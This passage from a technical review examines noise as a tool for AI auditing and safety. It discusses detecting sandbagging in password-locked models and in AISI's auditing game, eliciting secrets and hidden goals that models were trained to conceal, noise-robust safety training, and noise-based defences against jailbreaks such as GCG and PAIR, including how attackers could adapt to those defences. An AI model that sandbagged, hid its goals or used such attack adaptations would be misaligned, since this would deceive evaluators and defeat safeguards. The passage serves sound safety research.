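Suppose an answer involves k decisions at which the model could underperform, and noise prevents it from doing so at each one with probability q, independently. The whole answer is free of underperformance with probability

q^k.

If q, the chance that a single decision is free of the hidden behaviour, is 0.9, a one-letter answer is free of it 90% of the time, but a solution with 20 such decisions is free of it only 12% of the time. The model must also remain capable enough under noise to get every step right. Lucky guesses inflate scores on multiple-choice tests but almost never produce a correct multi-step solution.

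Treating the steps as independent is too pessimistic for weight noise or a fixed vector, because the same disturbance acts at every step and may disable the underperformance throughout. But written solutions pose another difficulty, because a password-locked model learns to imitate a weaker model, and once it has written a few weak lines, they become part of the text it continues.

A model can also give wrong multiple-choice answers simply because it favours one letter. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) lowered the multiple-choice score of Qwen3.5-4B by training it on a weaker model's answers. Much of the drop came from a nearly constant boost to the letter D. Subtracting an estimate of that boost raised accuracy on new questions from 53% to 73%, recovering more than half of the loss. Subtracting a single number could not repair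 a long solution in the same way.

Scoring a model by the letter it chooses can also exaggerate how much ability it has recovered. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, edited the activations of a model that had been further trained to scramble its internal state whenever the password was missing. The model recovered 89% of its hidden ability when scored by letter, but much of its text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when only coherent answers counted.

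The number of decisions that lead the model to underperform matters more than the length of its answer. In the word-problem experiment, the solutions were long, but the model mostly underperformed through one decision at the start, which some draws of noise could reverse.

### Why noise fails on most trained locks

Le and colleagues ran the broadest test of noise on password-locked models. They trained eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to answer grade-school science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then measured how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores each method closed.

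| Method | Share of the gap closed, range over eleven models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 90% to 103% |
| Setting the activations to their unlocked value along a chosen direction | 94% to 101% |
| Setting them to zero along that direction | 6% to 101% |
| Weight noise | 0% to 3% |
| The same kind of edit along a random direction | 0% to 1% |

These were one-letter answers, so answer length can't explain the failure. Le and colleagues traced it to how accuracy changes between the locked and unlocked states. They took the difference between a model's average activations when unlocked and when locked, and measured where each state lay along that direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. As they moved the activations from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way and then rose steeply.

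The threshold is therefore near −28 + 0.61 × 96 ≈ 31, and crossing it takes a push of about 59. This model's residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only 1/√1536, or 1/39, of its length along any given direction. A random vector would have to be about 2,300 long to push the activations by 59, which is 24 times the distance between the two states. Noise that large would probably destroy the ability before unlocking it. This calculation treats noise as a single vector at one layer, so it is only a rough guide to weight noise.

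The same measurements suggest why noise works better on models that are told to do badly. In those models, the honest state lay near zero along the corresponding direction, so weakening the signal to underperform moves the model towards honest behaviour. Noise can do this without targeting a particular direction. In many password-locked models, the unlocked state was far from zero, so weakening the signal isn't enough.

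However, this can't be the whole explanation. In Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-27B, zeroing the activations along the direction recovered 97% and 101% of the hidden ability, but weight noise recovered only 1% and 0%. Weakening the signal would have been enough in both models, but noise either failed to weaken it selectively or damaged too much else.

Niyigaba and colleagues tuned the scale of the weight noise, but the two password-locked Mistral models they tested still scored 15.6% and 15.5% under it. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised their scores to 57.8% and 51.4%. Two further models, given the extra training that scrambles internal states, scored 0.0% and 0.1% under noise. The password-locked Mistral in the original experiments now looks like an exception, since noise more than doubled its score.

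### Noise in the auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one team built five models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. The builders made the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a weaker model unless its input contained a particular cue.

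The researchers tried noise after the game, which the investigators had played without it. By then everyone knew which models were which, so a success would not have shown that the investigators could have won by using noise. The researchers added the noise through low-rank adapters. They first confirmed that it worked on models told to underperform, where the best score with noise was typically about twice the score without it.

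Cedar and Oak hid less of their ability than most prompted models do, which limits how high their improvement ratios can go. The last column of the table shows the ratio that complete recovery would produce, which is the unlocked score divided by the locked score.

| Model and test | Locked | Unlocked | After training on one example | Ratio for full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 92% | 1.20 |
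| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 37% | 45% | 54% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF (security puzzles) | 31% | 58% | 59% | 1.87 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 1.63 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF (security puzzles) | 28% | 41% | 64% | 1.46 |

Full recovery would give an average ratio of about 1.5. The average under noise was 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where they weren't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlapped so heavily that no cutoff would have separated them well, unlike in the original experiments.

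Cedar's ratio was as high as 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, that would raise the score in the table from 37% to 46%, about the level of the unlocked model. On BIG-Bench Hard, it would raise the score from 75% to 94%, above the unlocked model's 90%. A result better than full recovery suggests that picking the noised copy that scored highest by chance, out of many, inflated the ratio, or that the starting score happened to be low in that run.

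Taylor and colleagues did not add noise to the game's three benign models, so the evidence on honest behaviour comes from the unlocked versions of Cedar and Oak and from tasks on which they weren't sandbagging. The unlocked versions also improved under some noise, though often by slightly less than the locked ones.

The method worked to some extent on the security puzzles and tic-tac-toe, where a model takes many actions using software tools. The signal was noisier than on question answering but still detectable, which suggests that noise can recover more than short answers. Oak's largest gain was on tic-tac-toe, but this is hard to interpret because the paper describes Oak in one place as sandbagging only on security puzzles and in another as also sandbagging on tic-tac-toe.

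Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, said the method took a surprising amount of computation. Training on a single correct example took far less effort and restored full performance in both sandbagging models, as the table shows.

### Hidden ability or ordinary under-elicitation

A model can score below its ability without hiding anything, which researchers call under-elicitation. The prompt may not make the task clear, the answer format may be unfamiliar, or earlier training may have left the model with a bad habit. Baobab, one of the game's benign models, won or drew only 28% of its tic-tac-toe games, but reached 98% after training on a single example. Nobody had trained it to lose at tic-tac-toe, and the model it was built from scored only 18%.

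Noise could raise a model's score by disrupting whatever holds it down, whether or not the model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tested whether noise detected sandbagging in particular by comparing each improvement ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task, and found a correlation of 0.74. Locked and unlocked versions followed nearly the same trend, so models that had lost the same amount of performance gained about as much from noise whether they were sandbagging or not. Noise also raised Oak's score on BIG-Bench Hard, where Oak had scored 80% with or without the cue and its original model had scored 88%.

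The correlation is probably somewhat too high, because the score without noise is used to calculate both quantities. Suppose a model's true accuracy without noise is 50%, the original model's is 55%, and the best noised copy scores 54%. The true drop is 5 points and the ratio is 1.08. If bad luck lowers the measured score without noise to 45%, the drop becomes 10 points and the ratio 1.20. The same error raises both numbers, which by itself produces a correlation. It affects locked and unlocked models alike, so correcting for it would not make the method work as a detector of sandbagging.

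Gan and colleagues added weight noise to the original Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with nothing to recover, which scored 90% on their reasoning questions. Its accuracy changed by less than a point at first, then collapsed as the noise grew. Both explanations predict this result, so it can show that noise doesn't raise every score, but not why noise raises some.

Taylor and Bloom argue that password-locking is structurally the same as benign under-elicitation, because in both cases some change to the prompt makes the model perform better. They also suspect that Cedar and Oak had little understanding that they were underperforming. The builders had trained them to reproduce a weaker model's answers, which may have taught them to give worse answers out of habit rather than as a strategy.

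According to AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, so anyone who removes it without detecting it would miss a warning that the model may not be trustworthy.

### A control that would separate the two

The honest models in the original experiments had little ability left to recover, so they couldn't serve as a control for under-elicitation. A better control would be a model that scores as badly as the sandbagging model, but for an innocent reason. Researchers could make both from the same base model. They would give the sandbagging version a reason to score badly on the test and ask it questions to check that it understands this reason. They would give the benign version a confusing answer format or a bad habit, but no incentive to fail. Both should start at the same score and reach the same score after training on correct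 examples.

The researchers would then apply the same noise draws to both versions and compare their scores on questions that were not used to choose the noise level. If noise closed a similar share of the gap in both, the test would be detecting under-elicitation in general. If it closed a much larger share in the sandbagging version, the noise would be disrupting something specific to sandbagging.

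A version that needs fewer resources would use one model and change only whether a low score benefits it. Suppose the model can reach 80% after training, but scores 60% without an incentive to fail and 30% with one. If noise closes a fifth of any gap, whatever its cause, the scores rise to 64% and 40%. The gain is 4 points without the incentive and 10 with it, which looks like a special effect on sandbagging even though there is none. Researchers would have to compare the share of the gap closed rather than the points gained, and that share is 20% in both cases.

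Taylor and Bloom instead suggest training the benign models on examples of the test before the game, so that only the sandbaggers have performance left to recover. This would make the game fairer but less realistic, because an auditor can't assume that an unfamiliar model is fully elicited.

Any such test also needs several random draws, because a single random disturbance can have effects of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on steering an OLMo model's stories towards or away from a certain kind of event. A random direction, used as a control, lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. Compared with the random direction at the lower strength, steering towards the event raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering instead, steering away had the larger effect, with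 a fall of about 24 points against a rise of about 17.

The result of a control also depends on what researchers randomise. When Le and colleagues edited the right direction at randomly chosen layers, they still recovered 74% to 82% of the hidden ability in three password-locked models, while editing a random direction recovered almost nothing. If they had used only the random-layer control, their method would have looked much less specific than it was.

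### Secrets and hidden goals

Other researchers have used noise to look for hidden information rather than hidden ability. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. One gave hints about a word it would never say, another obeyed instructions written in an encoding it refused to translate, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A smaller language model read their replies and tried to guess the secret.

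Cywiński and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to the activations at one layer, using separate prompts to choose the layer and noise level. This did not significantly improve the guesses, and the slight gains came mostly from garbled text that happened to contain a clue, such as a gendered emoji. Writing the opening words of a confession for the model and letting it continue worked far better, succeeding more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Adding noise made that method less effective for both. Noise did make it more effective for the secret word, but they think this was peculiar to how training had suppressed that one word.

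A model with a hidden goal gave a similar result. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it. They then added the same random vector to a middle layer's activations at every token while asking the model questions such as what might explain its odd behaviour. At the most effective noise strength they tried, about 0.7% of answers revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

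That is roughly a fivefold increase, but both rates are very low. If each answer uses a new vector, an auditor would need about 330 answers at the 0.7% rate for a 90% chance of getting at least one that reveals the goal, and about 1,530 at the 0.15% rate. Only two or three of the 330 would reveal the goal, and a noised model also makes strange claims that are false. The method would therefore help most when the auditor can check each claim, for example by testing whether the supposed goal predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere.

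Samuel Marks, the paper's first author, warns against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, mainly because the model had been trained specifically not to reveal its goal. Marks compares this trained concealment to a reflex. Drunk people keep their reflexes but lose some of their ability to plan, and noise might similarly leave trained concealment intact while disrupting a model that works out what to hide as it goes along. Adding noise to other layers, or varying it between tokens, might have worked better.

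The same caution applies to the three models with secrets, which had also been trained to resist direct questions, and perhaps to password-locked models, which don't have to reason about when to underperform. Mistral Large rationalised its poor results without having been trained to underperform. It fits the other side of the comparison because noise restored its full score. Researchers could test the difference directly by giving two copies of a model the same secret, training one never to reveal it, giving the other only a reason to keep it, and adding the same noise to both.

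## Training and running models so that safety survives noise

Auditors add noise to try to break behaviour that hides something, but developers want refusals to keep working when rounding, faulty hardware or further training changes the model slightly. Ordinary safety training lowers the loss at the current weights without accounting for nearby weights. Several methods instead lower the loss across the current weights and those near them.

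### Average loss and worst loss

Let f(θ) be the safety loss of a model with weights θ. A developer can minimise its average under Gaussian noise,

average of f(θ + ρv), where the entries of v are independent draws from N(0, 1),

or its highest value within a distance r,

maximum of f(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ r.

Training to minimise the average loss over random weight changes protects against changes unrelated to refusals, such as Gaussian noise and, roughly, rounding error. To protect against every change up to length r, including the worst-case direction and harmful fine-tuning within that length, training minimises the maximum loss instead.

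For small changes, the average penalises the sum of the curvatures along all axes, as in the formula for training under noise. The maximum instead penalises the length of the gradient and the largest single curvature:

maximum ≈ f(θ) + r‖∇f(θ)‖ + (r²/2) × (largest curvature in any direction).

Suppose one model's loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of 9,000 others, while a second model's loss has a curvature of 1 in each of 10,000 directions. The curvatures add up to 10,000 in both models, so Gaussian noise raises their losses equally on average. If both gradients are zero, the worst step of a given length raises the first model's loss 1,000 times as much as the second's.

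Protection against the worst-case weight perturbation, ε, is stronger, but it is realistic only when the perturbation's length, r, is small, because models lose their abilities so quickly in the worst-case direction. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the usual method for reducing the maximum loss within distance r, therefore uses a small r. It approximates the worst ε with a single step of length r up the loss gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes two gradient calculations per training step instead of one.

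### Ten steps of zeroth-order refinement

Liu and colleagues aim at the average. They first give a model 100 ordinary gradient steps on 800 safety examples. They then pick the layers with the highest sensitivity scores, which in Llama-3-8B are layers 12, 24, 29 and 31, and apply ten refinement steps to those layers alone. Each refinement step draws a random direction v and measures the loss on both sides of the current weights:

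g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v.

The method averages eight such estimates and moves the weights in the opposite direction to the average. It is called "zeroth-order" because it needs only values of the loss, so it skips backpropagation, the backward pass that ordinary training uses to compute a gradient.

For small β, the fraction is close to v·∇f, the slope of the loss along v. Multiplying by v and averaging over many draws gives ∇f, because the entries of v are independent and have variance 1. For any β, the average of g is exactly the gradient of the smoothed loss, which is the average of f(θ + βv) over v. Each step therefore tends to lower the average loss around θ, not just the loss at θ.

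Liu and colleagues define the robustness gap as the rise in loss that noise causes on average:

R(θ) = [average of f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ).

The paper proves that if ordinary training has reached a point where ∇f = 0, one small refinement step shrinks the gap between the smoothed loss and f on average. A step of size η lowers the smoothed loss by an amount proportional to η, while f can fall only by an amount proportional to η², so the smoothed loss falls more when η is small enough. However, a hundred gradient steps are unlikely to bring a large model to such a point, and the paper gives no measurements of the gap before and after refinement.

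The estimates are also extremely noisy. With n weights, the average of eight estimates contains a random component about √(n/8) times as long as the true gradient, or about 32,000 times as long for 8 billion weights. Updating only four of the 32 layers lowers this ratio to about 10,000, which is one reason to expect layer selection to help. Ten such steps can make only limited progress unless the loss is sensitive to very few directions, as the paper's convergence proof assumes.

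### How much the refinement adds

The table shows the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B at each stage, averaged over the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard and phrase matching.

| Disturbance | Original | After 100 gradient steps | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| Quantization, W4A16 | 20.7% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Quantization, W4A4 | 34.7% | 23.8% | 19.1% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% |
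| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 21.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 31.5% | 24.5% | 22.3% |

More ordinary safety training lowered the rate by an average of 8.8 points across the five disturbances, and refinement lowered it by another 2.1, so most of the protection against noise came from the ordinary training. That training also raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4 and lowered benchmark accuracy by 1.2 points, while refinement barely changed either.

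The paper doesn't state how many requests it used, but it seems to have used 300, since its success rates without noise are all multiples of 1/300 (6.67%, for example, is 20 out of 300). This fits HarmBench, which has 300 requests once the 100 about copyrighted text are left out, as they are in the paper's subset. Many of the rates under noise are multiples of 1/900 but not of 1/300, which suggests three noise draws on the same 300 requests.

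At a success rate of 12%, the difference between two independent tests of 300 requests has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Refinement lowered the success rate measured by the HarmBench classifier by at most 2.4 points. The largest improvement on any scorer was under W4A4, where Llama Guard flagged 53 replies instead of 75. That is about 2.2 standard errors, but it is the best of 15 comparisons. Reusing the same requests makes the comparisons more precise than these standard errors suggest, and 13 of the 15 favoured refinement. However, all 15 used the same refined model, so they are far from independent.

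Other results in the paper suggest that refinement itself had even less effect. Liu and colleagues also refined the model on layers chosen by the two pruning scores, SNIP and WANDA. The three versions changed different layers, yet perplexity rose from 9.407 to 9.423 in all of them, and their success rates without noise were identical. At σ = 2, all three scored 10.7% on the HarmBench classifier, down from 12.0%. Something the three versions share probably caused most of this shift. It may be rounding, since the paper lists bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit number format, only for the layer-selected versions.

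Refining all the layers did not change any of the three success rates at σ = 2, which is odd for a method built around weight noise. Under W4A16 quantization, it reduced the number of successful attacks from 41 to 25, as measured by phrase matching. This gain may be due to chance, because a tiny change in a weight can push it to a different rounding level, and Kaya's experiments showed that rounding errors of the same size can make refusals more or less frequent. Repeating the refinement with several random seeds would show whether the gain is reliable.

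Liu and colleagues checked whether ten more gradient steps would work as well as refinement. The extra steps left higher average success rates under every disturbance they compared. Refinement took 152 seconds and used 26 gigabytes of memory, while the extra steps took 1,147 seconds and used 82 gigabytes. A developer still needs the same hardware for the whole procedure, because other gradient steps come before refinement.

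### Noise throughout training

Chen and colleagues added noise from the start of training. At each step, their optimiser, GO, adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights, computes the gradient, and applies it to the original weights. This optimises the average-loss objective directly and needs only one gradient per step. They used GO to train a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model on web text and compared it with models trained with SAM and with AdamW, a standard optimiser.

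The noise slightly slowed learning. After 300,000 steps, the loss on web text was 2.97 with GO and 2.94 with AdamW. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised that loss to 3.37 for the GO model and 3.49 for the AdamW model, so forgetting, measured by the increase, was about a quarter lower with GO. Both models learned the new task at nearly the same rate.

Another set of runs shows how the two objectives differ. The figures are again losses on web text, and the fine-tuning data was C4, a different collection of web pages. The distances are calculated from the paper's units and the size of the model.

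| Training method | No change | Noise, σ = 0.02 | Noise, σ = 0.035 | Fine-tuned, distance 1.7 | Fine-tuned, distance 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.41 | 6.26 | 8.53 |
| SAM, r = 1 | 3.08 | 3.32 | 5.01 | 3.59 | 8.26 |
| GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.52 | 3.84 | 6.69 |

Training on the average gave the best protection against Gaussian noise, as the theory predicts. SAM gave the best protection when fine-tuning moved the weights about as far as SAM had trained for, but it lost nearly all of its advantage when fine-tuning moved them farther. A developer who expects light fine-tuning might therefore prefer SAM, despite its extra computation.

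Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to Gaussian noise reliably predicts how little it will forget in fine-tuning, but one of their own baselines is an exception. A mild form of continuous dropout, which adds random noise during training, made the model much more resistant to Gaussian noise than AdamW did, with a loss of 3.25 instead of 3.68 at σ = 0.02. Yet the dropout model forgot more when fine-tuned on C4, where its loss reached 8.89, compared with 7.13 for the AdamW model at the same distance.

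None of these models had safety training, so the experiment measured forgotten language skills rather than lost refusals. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a model with billions of parameters, which would have to be trained with noise from the beginning to match the experiment.

### The worst case in one part of the network

Worst-case training can restrict a model more than its developer wants, because it flattens the loss in directions unrelated to safety. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) apply it to only about 1% of the network's neurons. They train a linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe answers by the model's final activations, then select the MLP neurons whose output vectors align most closely with the direction it finds. In a preliminary test, disturbing fewer than 0.5% of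 the neurons, selected this way, accounted for over 80% of the rise in worst-case loss.

Their method, ShaPO, then trains the model on pairs of safer and less safe answers. Every fifth step, it moves the selected neurons' weights a short distance up the gradient, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update all the weights. Written as an objective, it minimises

maximum of f(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ r that change only the selected neurons.

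Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate across four benchmarks that differed from the training data, as scored by two judge models, was 22.9% after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 1.4% after ShaPO. But Dr.DPO, an existing variant designed to tolerate mislabelled pairs, had already reached 2.1%. A version of ShaPO that also uses a separate reward model reached 0.7%.

A controlled comparison isolates the effect of the worst-case step. Every row uses the DPO loss, and the figures are average success rates on the four unfamiliar benchmarks.

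| Neurons disturbed in training | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random selection | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Selected for safety | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Disturbing just the selected neurons improved results by 2.5 to 2.8 points, only 0.5 to 1.0 more than disturbing the whole network. On requests similar to the training data, the method made almost no difference, so most of the fall from 22.9% to 1.4% must come from the better preference loss that ShaPO builds on. Combining the worst-case step with Dr.DPO and a reward model produced large relative reductions of less than one percentage point each, from 2.25% to 1.30% according to one judge and from 0.35% to 0.09% according to the other.

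ShaPO flattened the loss. The largest curvature was 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. Yang, Tao and colleagues estimate that the distance a model can move before becoming unsafe is proportional to 1/√(largest curvature). By that formula, a model trained with ShaPO can move about 23% further than one trained with Dr.DPO, if both start with the same loss. The researchers haven't confirmed this prediction, because they tested new kinds of requests and mislabelled training data but not refusals under weight noise. Training with ShaPO took 89 minutes, compared with 46 for DPO.

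### Practising against harmful fine-tuning

A developer who expects harmful fine-tuning can simulate it during safety training. Of two methods from 2024, Vaccine trains a model to stay safe when its internal activations shift in a harmful direction, and Booster simulates a harmful change to the weights. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a method called VaccineBooster.

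Each training step begins with a batch of harmful requests and compliant answers. The method computes the gradient g_h that would teach the model those answers, takes a trial step of length ε in the harmful direction, and computes the gradient g̃_h at the new position. It then restores the weights. Next it turns to a batch of safe refusals, shifts the attention outputs by a fixed distance in the direction that most raises the loss on them, and computes the safety gradient g_s under that shift. The model's update uses

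g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h).

For a small ε, the difference g_h − g̃_h is approximately ε times the gradient of ‖g_h‖. Moving the weights against this difference therefore makes the harmful gradient smaller, so an attacker's first steps of fine-tuning should make less progress. Vaccine shifts the attention outputs for a different reason, to keep the model safe even if fine-tuning disturbs its activations.

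Akram and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning the protected models on 500 harmful examples and then asking ten harmful questions. Every model had refused all ten before the fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model protected by the combined method refused two, the one protected by Vaccine's part alone refused three, and the one protected by Booster's part alone refused five. But the combined-method model's replies had the lowest score on OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315, compared with 0.411 and 0.401 for the other two, which suggests they contained less harmful content.

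These differences are too small to rank the methods. A gap between five and two refusals out of ten would arise by chance about a third of the time, and in a second run of the combined method the model refused four instead of two. The experiment didn't include an undefended model for comparison, so it can't show how much any of the defences helped. Each training step needs about four forward and backward passes instead of one. The developer does this extra computation only once, before releasing the model for others to fine-tune.

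### Noise while the model runs

Noise can also protect a trained model, because some jailbreak prompts fail on slightly changed copies of the model they were written for. Peng and colleagues found this with prompts that other researchers had written to jailbreak Llama 2 and Vicuna. The Llama 2 result comes from only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model, so each prompt accounts for 17 percentage points of the success rate.

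A likely reason is that an automated search fitted many of these prompts to one exact set of weights and stopped as soon as they worked, so they may succeed only by a thin margin. A small random change can then break the attack without disrupting the model's ordinary refusals, which have wider margins. Peng and colleagues suggest randomly changing the weights before each reply, but they call this a naive defence.

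Adding noise to the prompt is more practical than rewriting billions of weights. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, add it to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens when they enter the model. Their method, RESTA, works as follows:

1. Make ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and add different noise to the user's part of each.
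2. Let the model choose the next token for each copy, and keep the most common choice.
3. Add that token to all the copies and repeat until the reply has 20 tokens.
4. Write the rest of the reply from the original prompt, without noise.

The method protects only the opening because a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. This also limits the extra computation. A 150-token reply needs 330 token calculations instead of 150, but a 1,000-token reply needs only 18% more. The model must also process the prompt 11 times, though it can do so in parallel.

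The next table gives results for three attacks. GCG adds optimised nonsense text to a request, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request persuasively, and RS combines a handwritten template with a random search. AlpacaEval measures the quality of ordinary answers, and IFEval measures how well the model follows exact instructions.

| Model and attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, RESTA | AlpacaEval, before and after | IFEval, before and after |
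|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, GCG | 94% | 9% | 61.5 → 57.7 | 47.0 → 31.4 |
| Vicuna 13B, PAIR, weaker noise | 84% | 50% | 61.5 → 60.5 | 47.0 → 44.4 |
| Vicuna 13B, PAIR, stronger noise | 84% | 30% | 61.5 → 50.3 | 47.0 → 27.5 |
| Vicuna 13B, RS | 96% | 44% | 61.5 → 59.2 | 47.0 → 34.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, RS | 69% | 0% | 51.0 → 48.9 | 38.3 → 36.8 |

RESTA worked best against attacks that use nonsense text and much less well against persuasive rewriting, whose meaning survives small changes to the embeddings. It made Llama 2 only slightly less useful, but on Vicuna, noise strong enough to stop GCG cut the model's ability to follow exact instructions by a third. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt, stopped GCG about as well but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 27.8.

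A developer can stop GCG more easily by filtering out prompts with high perplexity than by adding noise. Hase and colleagues found that such a filter rejected every GCG attack and fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. The filter was nearly useless against the other attacks, so noise is more valuable against those, even though it stops fewer of them than of GCG attacks.

Voting helps only when noise defeats the attack in most of the copies. Suppose the ten copies vote independently for either a refusal or a compliant opening. If the attack succeeds on each copy with probability 30%, the compliant opening gets at least six votes only 5% of the time. If the attack succeeds with probability 70%, the compliant opening gets at least six votes 85% of the time, and voting makes the model less safe than a single noisy copy.

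An attacker who knows about the defence can aim for the second case by searching for a prompt that works on average over many noisy copies of the model. This uses the developer's average-loss objective against the defence. Peng and colleagues make the same point about changing the weights. Testing each candidate prompt on ten copies takes about ten times the computation, but the attack is still possible. An attacker using PAIR wouldn't need a new method, because they could send its prompts to the defended model and revise the ones that fail.

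Hase and colleagues used attack prompts written for the undefended models, so an attacker who adapts to the defence would probably succeed more often than they reported. A harder test would optimise the prompts against RESTA and let the attacker retry each one, since a prompt that fails once may succeed under new noise. It would also include plain harmful requests, because the noise that breaks a jailbreak can also weaken an ordinary refusal.
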